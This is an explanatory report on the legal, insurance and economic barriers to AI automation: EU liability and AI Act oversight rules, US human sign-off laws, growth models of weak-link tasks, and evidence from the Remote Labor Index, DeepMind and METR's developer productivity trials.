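The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Injured people still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to show that the maker was careless. Because a defect in an AI system can be extremely hard to prove, a court must presume one if the maker fails to hand over relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

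The directive also limits how far human sign-off protects an AI's maker. If a defective AI misses a tumour and a careless doctor signs the report, the patient can claim the whole loss from the maker. The maker may then try to recover some of it from the doctor under national law, but it cannot use the doctor's mistake or a contract to reduce what it owes the patient. A firm that sells someone else's AI under its own name also counts as a maker. Makers remain responsible for faulty updates and missing safety updates while they control the software.

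The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and the loss of private data, so it doesn't cover losses from a bad investment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agents lose, and that JPMorgan's clients bear its agent's losses. Makers are also not liable if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect.

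It is unclear whether this will speed up adoption. Hospitals may worry less about AI if patients can sue its maker, but makers may charge more or restrict how hospitals use it.

Each country has to write the directive into national law, and not all were ready. A tracker by the law firm Covington (2025), updated in June 2026, listed Hungary as having adopted its law and nine other countries as having published bills. The German parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's parliament still had no government bill five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

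The directive covers makers and sellers. Claims that a hospital or an employer used AI carelessly still depend mostly on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for it to be revived, while the centre-right said Europe had enough rules.

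### When the law requires a human decision

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

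Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some police and border uses are exempt. Article 14 also calls for overseers to stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine too much, but awareness may not be enough to correct that bias.

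The human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the act that summer. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that these dates cover the oversight rules. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission can also limit the act where existing product law has similar requirements. A European hospital that wants to use autonomous AI in 2026 is therefore dealing mainly with medical device and professional rules.

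American states have written narrower rules, some of which require a human to make the decision. In California, health insurers can use AI when they review care, but since January 2025 only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny it as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Texas law bars reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part. Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own that same year, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates.

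The insurance rules apply only to denials, so insurers can approve requests automatically. If an insurer automatically approves 90 percent of requests and the other 10 percent need a three-minute sign-off, the average request takes 0.3 minutes of human time. This raises the maximum speedup for a ten-minute review from 3.3 times to 33 times. The rules also require a person to check the decisions where a mistake could hurt a patient, since a wrong denial can keep someone from getting treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

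### Insurers' exclusions

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes optional forms that let American business insurers exclude harm from generative AI. The forms come from Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, and took effect in January 2026. They define generative AI as any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", so the exclusion could apply to a builder who asks a chatbot to draft a safety plan.

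*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August, and no replacement cover from insurers whose policies state regulators oversee. That is a small number in a country with millions of businesses, although the count may be incomplete. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. Policies that don't mention AI may be a more common problem. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies don't, so a firm may learn whether it has cover only when it makes a claim.

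Mousa cites Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion as an example of malpractice insurers' reluctance to cover AI. But Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes it as wording for policies that protect company directors, professional firms and people who manage other people's money. It is therefore better evidence of insurers' general attitude toward AI than of what coverage hospitals can buy.

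Some insurers may decide to price AI risk instead of excluding it, and customers can press for that when they renew. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His view is unsurprising, since brokers earn money when firms buy cover, but cyber insurance is a precedent for pricing the risk. Insurers added exclusions for data breaches to general policies in the 2010s, and firms now buy separate cyber cover. Insurers will need claims records to price AI risk in the same way, and those will be scarce while a person still signs off on most AI decisions.

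### Where the barriers have moved

All four barriers have eased for IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease. The FDA authorised it in 2018 to work without a doctor reading the images. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, carries product liability insurance and promises to compensate clinics for harm from the software's misreadings if they follow the label exactly. Insurers have had a billing code for this kind of automated eye exam since 2021, and Medicare pays for it. In the trial behind the software's approval, it missed about one in eight patients with the disease. But the disease usually develops slowly and patients should have an exam every year, so a later exam can often catch a case that an earlier one missed.

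Europe has allowed something similar in radiology itself. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays that show no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists.

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The state suspended its usual rules for the trial, Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for the AI, and patients pay a small fee themselves, so the pilot doesn't depend on health insurers.

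Mercedes-Benz accepts responsibility for crashes that its Drive Pilot system causes while in control. In the United States, the system can take control only on certain motorways in slow, heavy traffic, in daylight and good weather. Mercedes reportedly left the feature out of its updated S-Class in 2026 because few buyers wanted it at the price, even though the company accepted liability.

In most of these examples, the company offers to carry the risk only within narrow limits that exclude the hardest cases. These limits make the risk small enough to price, and each year of use produces the claims records an insurer would need before widening them. As a result, automation may advance one condition or one group of patients at a time, even if the underlying AI improves much faster.

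### Protection for patients or for professionals

Sign-off is meant to protect patients from errors that would otherwise go unchecked. A faulty algorithm can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, while a bad doctor harms only their own patients. A doctor can also recognise a case unlike anything in the training data, which matters because many models perform worse at a new hospital.

The other reading is that professionals use the rules to protect their incomes. Radiologists are among the best-paid doctors in America, their employers can't fill vacancies, and Medicare will pay only if one of them does the final read. The FDA requires autonomous software to refuse images that are too poor to read, but no equivalent test stops a tired doctor from reading the last of 200 scans in a night. Doctors also signed every report after clinics adopted mammogram software, and this did not prevent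 the needless biopsies that followed.

Both readings are probably right about different rules. The FDA's approach looks more like safety regulation, because a company can get software approved for autonomous use by producing evidence, as IDx-DR's maker did. A payment rule that requires a doctor's final read however accurate the software becomes is harder to justify on safety grounds, although Medicare may want to avoid paying for millions of cheap, unnecessary automated scans. Wanting someone to hold responsible is a weak argument for sign-off, since an insured company can compensate a patient at least as well as a doctor can.

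Regulators could find out which sign-off rules protect patients by measuring how often the people signing catch errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to the scans. A hospital could add old scans with known diagnoses, and deliberately wrong AI reports, to a radiologist's daily list. If radiologists caught most of the planted errors, that would support keeping the signature requirement. If they caught few, the hospital would be paying for a check that gives patients false reassurance.

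## How long bottlenecks last

A legislature can end a sign-off rule by changing the law, but a bottleneck that consists of work lasts until a machine can do the work more cheaply than a person, which has often taken decades. Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950 and used that estimate to project economic growth under AI. Their slower projection depends on the assumptions that research doesn't concentrate on the weakest tasks, that digital workers can't replace people, and that firms can't redesign production to avoid a weak link.

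### Automation since 1950

No official record shows which tasks machines did in which year, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. At that pace, machines would take over half of today's human tasks in 41 years. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2 percent a year, so taking over half would take about 17 years.

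The gain from automating a task comes slowly too. A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it saves almost nothing at first. The saving grows because machines improve faster than people, by 3.6 percentage points a year or more in Jones and Tonetti's estimate. If a task costs $20 by either method today, and nothing else changes, the machine will do it for about $10 in 20 years. People improve very little at any single task. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays now than one was in 1950.

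Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. TFP grew by about 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. At σ = 0.3, freezing automation would have removed 87 percent of that growth, so productivity would have risen by about 12 percent instead of about 140 percent. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but those tasks would have become so cheap that improving them further would hardly have mattered.

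The 87 percent falls to 57 percent at σ = 0.1. The chatbot's count is a bigger source of doubt. If machines took over tasks at half the speed it reported, their estimated lead over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the calculation would no longer show that freezing automation would have slowed growth much. Automation could still have mattered a great deal in that case, because Jones and Tonetti's estimates are lower bounds.

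### Two simulated futures

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti added a feedback loop to their model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Machines can also take over research tasks.

In one simulation, AI continues past trends, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than they would have been at today's growth rate.

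The other simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so something outside the model, such as energy, would have to limit growth by then. In a newer version that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in this simulation reaches 13 percent by 2040.

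Output per hour in the American economy as a whole is growing at about half the faster simulation's starting rate, so that simulation already doesn't match the real economy. The slower simulation may not be right either, since machines could speed up later.

### The last few percent

Each simulation has three versions, which differ only in whether machines can ever do the last few tasks.

| The last tasks | Growth in the long run | Who earns the income |
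|---|---|---|
| People always do about 3 percent of tasks | Falls to about 0.5 percent a year | Eventually almost all goes to workers |
| The human share shrinks towards zero but never gets there | Depends on the strength of the feedback loop | Owners of capital keep a little over a third |
| Machines eventually do everything | Explodes | Eventually almost all goes to owners of capital |

If people always have to do some essential tasks, growth ends up lower than it is today. Once machines do everything else in unlimited amounts, output can grow only as fast as people get better at their remaining tasks, and Jones and Tonetti put that improvement at 0.5 percent a year. Their candidates for the remaining tasks include calming a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If machines did 95 percent of all tasks in unlimited amounts,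 output would rise about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 before growth slowed to that rate.

In the slower simulation, the three versions are indistinguishable for about 75 years, because the economy still has so many other tasks to automate. People now do about 19 percent of tasks. If that share fell by 1.7 percent a year, it would take more than a century to reach 3 percent. The decline speeds up in the simulation, so it takes somewhat less time, but whether machines could ever do the last 3 percent makes no difference until the share gets close to that level. Growth figures from the next few decades therefore can't show whether some weak links are permanent. If the share fell at the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent a year, it would reach 3 percent in about 44 years, so whether some weak links are permanent would matter much sooner.

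In the middle version, where the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the outcome depends on how strongly output feeds back into research. Jones and Tonetti measure this feedback with Φ. If research spending grows 1 percentage point faster, income per person eventually grows Φ points faster. That extra income pays for more research, which raises growth again. If Φ is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and growth settles down, but if it is above 1, each round adds more and growth explodes.

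Φ is 0.95 in the slower simulation and 2.06 in the faster one. At 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year, but so gradually that nobody alive today would see it reach that rate. At 2.06, the growth explosion still takes about 40 years, because people first have to finish automating the weak links.

A Φ of 0.95 is too close to 1 to tell whether the economy is above or below that threshold. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its figures are slightly inconsistent. It uses a long-run capital share of 36 percent, but its formula and listed settings give 41 percent, which would make Φ about 1.1. The result that growth will be slow over the next few decades is more reliable, since it comes mainly from the low starting rate of automation.

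### Aiming research at the weak link

The first premise looks weak because, as *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out, firms have strong reasons to aim research at their bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's own formula, with σ = 0.3, if one of two equally costly tasks becomes ten times cheaper, the other rises to about 83 percent of costs. Making this lagging task 10 percent cheaper then saves about five times as much as making the first one 10 percent cheaper, so a company that sells improvements has far more to gain from working on the lagging task. Bottlenecks should therefore attract research money for as long as they last.

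But money may not be enough if the lagging task is also the hardest to learn. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns a task from data that firms generate by doing it. A firm that does a neglected task produces data that would help everyone automate it later, but the firm has no reason to consider that benefit. When tasks are complements, markets therefore put too little capital into tasks that lack data, and the bottlenecks last longer than they need to.

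Farboodi and colleagues also find that, if the capital stock stays fixed, the last tasks are automated very slowly. In their model, each halving of the human share takes longer than the one before, perhaps ten years, then 20, then 40, whereas at a constant annual rate each would take equally long. Machines could do these tasks, but people keep them because the computing would cost more than their time.

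Two changes to the model speed this up. If what an AI learns from one task helps it with similar ones, and a chain of such similarities connects all tasks, machines eventually take over nearly all tasks for any value of σ. If firms can also keep adding capital, growth explodes, although wages stagnate. Farboodi and colleagues' model therefore gives a reason to expect markets to neglect weak links for a while, but no reason to expect permanent neglect.

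AI may also change what kind of research firms do. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI at first makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, so firms attempt more radical inventions. Past a certain point, AI can push firms back to small improvements, because rivals invent so quickly that a breakthrough earns money for less time. A weak link that needs a breakthrough could then last longer.

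The evidence they review is mixed. One study of papers published between 1980 and 2025 found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. But the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, removed a bottleneck, and research then increased most on proteins whose shapes nobody had known.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* also doubts Jones and Tonetti's assumption that ideas will keep getting harder to find at the rate economists have measured in the past. AI could plausibly change that rate by helping scientists search and combine earlier work. The model represents this difficulty with a parameter set to −2. If AI moved it to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ in the slower simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode there too.

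### Digital workers

People are scarce in Jones and Tonetti's model because their number grows by only 1 percent a year. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. Suppose digital workers can do a lagging task and start out at 1 percent of the number of people who do it. If their number doubles every year, they will match the number of people in under seven years and outnumber them ten to one after ten years.

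Jones and Tonetti could reply that their model already includes something like digital workers, since its machines can fully replace people within a task and firms can build as many as they can afford. Digital workers change the result only if they are good at the tasks that people still do. In the model, a digital worker that can program but can't rewire a house is another machine for a task that was already becoming cheap. The disagreement is over how uneven AI's abilities will be.

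Bayesian Investor expects them to become fairly even soon. The post argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. Bayesian Investor predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The post attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to timing.

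The prediction depends on physical tasks following the same trend as cognitive ones. AI has quickly reached human level on many cognitive benchmarks, and Bayesian Investor claims that the same will happen with physical tasks, where hardware engineering is now the main constraint. The slow spread of robotaxis and the trouble with home robots are reasons for doubt. Jones uses self-driving cars as his example of slow change, noting that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a driverless race in 2005.

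### Work the economy can grow without

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) drops Jones and Tonetti's assumption that every task is essential. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if continued economic growth requires people or machines to do ever more of it, or pushes its price up without limit. He calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays bounded.

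His examples of bottleneck work include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping the peace. Supplementary work might include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists. People would miss these, but a shortage wouldn't stop the economy from growing. By this test, some of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti think people may always do wouldn't hold back growth. Professional sport, for example, could stay human for centuries without slowing anything else. Rewiring buildings is more likely to be a bottleneck, because offices and factories need it.

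Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work at some finite computing cost, and that computing power keeps growing. Under those assumptions, machines end up doing all the bottleneck work. Suppose electricians earn $50 an hour and a robot that does the same work costs $500 an hour to run. As the rest of the economy grows, wiring becomes scarcer relative to everything else and its price rises. When electricians cost $500 an hour, builders start using robots and the price stops rising. A bottleneck can be permanent only if no machine could do the work at any price.

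The obvious objections to Restrepo's argument are physical work and the human touch. He assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a job needs. He also argues that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether a parent would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child. His argument applies less to legal rules. A law that requires a doctor's signature applies however cheap the machine is, so legal bottlenecks could outlast physical ones if voters want to keep them.

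It is also uncertain when AI could relieve the bottlenecks. Restrepo reports that the economy's computers can together perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain performs an estimated 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Matching eight billion brains would take between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computing as there is now. Computing power has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and if that pace continued, closing the gap would take roughly 25 to 40 years. AI could relieve the main bottlenecks much sooner, since it doesn't have to replace everyone and may need less computing than a brain to do a job.

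In the long run of Restrepo's model, people still earn wages, but no more than it would cost to replace them with computing. The economy grows with computing power, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. He expects steady rather than explosive growth because the computing each task requires eventually stops falling in the model.

Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Restrepo, most human work isn't important enough to automate. The paper makes the weaker claim that people may keep some supplementary work. Workers also gain little from keeping it. Firms leave it to them because so many people are available to do it that their pay stays below the cost of a machine.

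### Designing around the weak link

Engineers often remove a difficult task instead of teaching a machine to do it. A robot that struggles to fit a floppy rubber gasket can squeeze out a line of sealant instead. A machine that turns screws doesn't need a hand to hold a screwdriver, because engineers can attach the tool to its arm. Moravec's paradox compares machines with people at the same task, so it has little bearing on a factory that no longer needs the task.

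Jones and Tonetti partly allow for this. Their model has a fixed list of tasks, but the way of doing each one can change, as when farmers went from tilling soil by hand to using an ox and plough, and later a satellite-guided tractor. Each new method counts as an improvement in the machine, so redesign can speed up a task but can't remove it from the list.

Redesign works best in new buildings. An engineer who plans a factory can choose parts that robots handle well, but a plumber has to work around pipes installed decades ago. Repairs are also irregular because breakdowns vary. Even in factories, workers still assemble most of the electrical cable bundles in cars, because cables bend unpredictably and each model needs a different bundle. Old buildings and machines could keep many people employed long after new factories stop needing their labor.

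Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, calls full automation the weakest point in his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he accepts that AI that did 99 percent of the work of science might speed it up far less than AI that did all of it. An AI might design experiments but be unable to run them, or run them and then have to wait for a regulator's approval. He responds that only a few activities need complete automation. AI that could develop better computers, solar panels, space probes, and mining and manufacturing robots might be enough to start explosive growth in energy and materials.

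This only partly solves the problem. Building solar panels and robots still requires mines, power lines and repairs, and Karnofsky admits that he hasn't shown how to remove the human steps. Even if the number of machines grew rapidly, the supply of what people want might not grow as fast. If people mostly wanted care for their parents and teachers for their children, and robots could provide neither, the economy would still have Baumol's cost disease.

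### AI that improves AI

Software research could be the exception, because it needs less physical work than almost any other kind of research and produces the tool that does the research. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't show AI research speeding up faster than other research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors that help each other. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help programmers.

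One growth model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research everywhere. Ideas also get harder to find, which works against both loops. If the loops together outweigh this effect, growth explodes. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years.

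Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti's own formula helps explain why. Suppose machines do their tasks in unlimited amounts, and people concentrate on what is left. At σ = 0.3, output can rise about 2.7-fold each time machines take over half of the remaining human tasks. If each halving takes 41 years, as it would at the pace since 1950, output grows about 2.4 percent a year. If each takes five years, output grows more than 20 percent a year, even though tasks are just as hard to substitute for each other.

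The six-year result rests on the disputed assumption that software research is completely automated. It also depends on how much adding researchers can speed up a project. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that limits on running research in parallel could delay an explosion. A thousand AI researchers can test a thousand ideas at once, but most of them have to wait if each test depends on the result of the last.

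Forethought, a research organisation, estimates the odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It puts them at about 50 percent for AI that writes better AI software, 65 percent for AI that designs better chips and 80 percent for AI that helps manufacture more chips. These estimates are judgements that draw on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so they do not independently support the simulation. The chip loops have better odds, but they depend on factories, which take time to build.

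### Evidence from digital work

If weak links came only from physical tasks and legal rules, AI should already be close to completing work that involves neither. The Remote Labor Index tests this with freelance projects that people do entirely on a computer. According to The Decoder, the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the AI passes only if its work is at least as good.

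The best AI agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8 percent in July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2.

Such a leap doesn't require an equally large jump in ability. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, a pass rate of 2.5 percent means each step succeeds about 69 percent of the time. At 15.8 percent, each step succeeds 83 percent of the time, and at 41.3 percent, 92 percent of the time. When the steps improve steadily, the pass rate for whole projects rises slowly for a long time and then quickly.

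The change also affects whether using AI saves money. The average project was worth $600. Suppose a client pays $80 to run the AI and check the result, and hires a freelancer if the work isn't good enough. At a pass rate of 2.5 percent, trying AI first adds about $65 to the average bill. At 41.3 percent, it cuts the bill by 28 percent. The break-even point is about 13 percent, which the best models passed between the launch of the index and July 2026. Firms would have had little reason to use AI for such projects in early 2026, so a survey of them at that time would have been a poor guide to the end of the year.

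Freelance projects are easier to automate than most office jobs because they come with written instructions and end with a file the client can inspect. The index therefore shows how fast AI is removing weak links within a well-defined project, but gives much less information about the integration work around it.

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is a harder test because its staff know the tools well and have good reason to use them. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article in the technology publication Decrypt, reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and its internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. It credited the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model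 to more computing power and organisational investment.

Six weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. He told the Financial Times that AI-assisted improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google released four of them between October 13 and November 18. AI now helps DeepMind's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, but Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

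Both accounts may be right, because AI can help a great deal while progress stays steady if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Four releases in five weeks are also a sign of faster product development, which doesn't necessarily mean that the models' capabilities are improving faster. But Kavukcuoglu was speaking after three more releases, so his account may reflect a real change since October.

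The 88 percent figure gives a rough idea of how much output could still grow. Suppose all code changes take equally long and AI saves no time on those that involve a person. Removing people from the other 12 percent would then let the same staff complete at most 14 percent more changes. AI surely saves time on many of the changes that involve a person, so the true gain is probably larger. But the pattern matches weak-link models, which predict that most of the gain comes when the last of the work is automated. Cutting the share that needs a person from 88 to 78 percent would raise the limit from 1.14 times the original output to 1.28. Cutting it from 20 to 10 percent would raise the limit from five times to ten.

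## The record of forecasts built on AI capability

Predicting when machines will take over a job requires estimating both when AI will be able to do the work and how long firms will then take to hand it over. Many famous forecasts were made by estimating only when AI would manage the cognitive part of a job and assuming that automation would soon follow, as Hinton did for radiologists. Critics often include the robotaxi forecasts of the 2010s among these, but those were wrong mainly because the AI took longer than expected.

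A few spectacular failures can't establish that forecasts of this kind systematically overestimate how fast automation happens, as some critics conclude, because unbiased forecasters also make large mistakes, about half of them in each direction. Out of ten independent, unbiased forecasts, eight or more would be overestimates only about 5 percent of the time, so eight overestimates in ten would be fairly good evidence of bias. But someone would have to choose the ten forecasts before knowing the results, and all ten would have to be about automation, because forecasts of test scores or company revenue can be wrong for different reasons.

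### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published the most famous estimate, *The Future of Employment*, in 2013. It is still the standard baseline for classifying occupations by their exposure to computers, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations entirely. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model relating these judgments to features of each job, such as the need for dexterity, originality or persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. About 47 percent of American workers were in occupations with a probability above 70 percent. Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do these jobs within "perhaps a decade or two."

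Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimates only what computers could potentially do. They wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. As a forecast of job losses, the figure has been badly wrong so far, since American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and nearly 160 million in 2025, though the two decades it covers run until 2033.

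Total employment is a poor test because new jobs can hide the loss of old ones, so individual occupations are more informative. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99 percent probability of computerization and accountants 94 percent. Over the following decade, the number of American telemarketers fell by more than half (some of the work moved abroad), while the number of accountants and auditors grew from about 1.1 million to 1.4 million. Workers could therefore learn very little about the next ten years from a score close to certainty.

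The main weakness was treating each occupation as a single thing that computers either could or couldn't do. In 2016, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using the tasks that individual workers said they did. They put the share of jobs at high risk at 9 percent instead of 47, because many of the jobs also included tasks that computers couldn't do. Exposure scores can mislead for the same reason.

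### Developers who expected a speed-up

A randomised trial gives a cleaner test, because the forecasters made numerical predictions before anyone knew the result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

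The programmers listed 246 real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They recorded their total time on each task, including changes that a reviewer asked for. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

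| Who made the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Programmers, before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Programmers, after the study | 20% shorter |
| Economists | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

On these figures, programmers would expect a two-hour task to take 91 minutes with AI, but it would take 143, and afterwards they would think it had taken about 96. The economists were no more cautious than the machine learning experts, although economists usually argue that change will be slow. The programmers' belief afterwards is more worrying for anyone who relies on surveys, because they had just done the work and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

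The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including that the programmers already knew their code very well and that much of what mattered about the code was not written down. Both would apply less to a newcomer or a new project. The trial was also small, and the margin of error for the extra time ran from 2 to 39 percent. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before.

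Other studies found that AI helped. People finished coding tasks 21 percent faster with AI in one laboratory experiment and 56 percent faster in another, and field studies found gains of 14 to 51 percent in measures such as the number of code changes. These studies have weaknesses too, because laboratory tasks are simpler than real ones and a programmer with AI can produce more code without getting more done. Still, citing only METR's trial means picking the result that best fits the case for overestimation. The trial also measured how AI affects the programmers who use it, so it can't show how fast firms replace programmers.

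### What METR has found since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. Neither result rules out zero effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6 percent overall, and 12 percent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to speed up substantially.

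METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

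The bias can be large. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on four of them and does nothing for the rest. AI then saves 20 percent of the total time. If the programmer withholds three of those four tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be only 7 percent.

Asking people directly gives much higher figures. In the spring, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They put the increase in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR separates speed from value because AI encourages people to do things that were not worth doing before. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week without needing it very much.

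Even the lower figures are doubtful. The same workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. In the same months, the programmers in the first trial expected a similar gain in speed, with AI cutting their time by 24 percent and so making them 1.32 times as fast, but they turned out to be slower. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Separately, METR (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with the coding agent Claude Code to estimate that tasks went 1.5 to 13 times as fast. Its author treats this as an upper limit, since people use the tool mainly where it helps most.

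METR's newest experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the selection problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures only the gain from a better model, which was 1.8-fold on a task with a clear goal.

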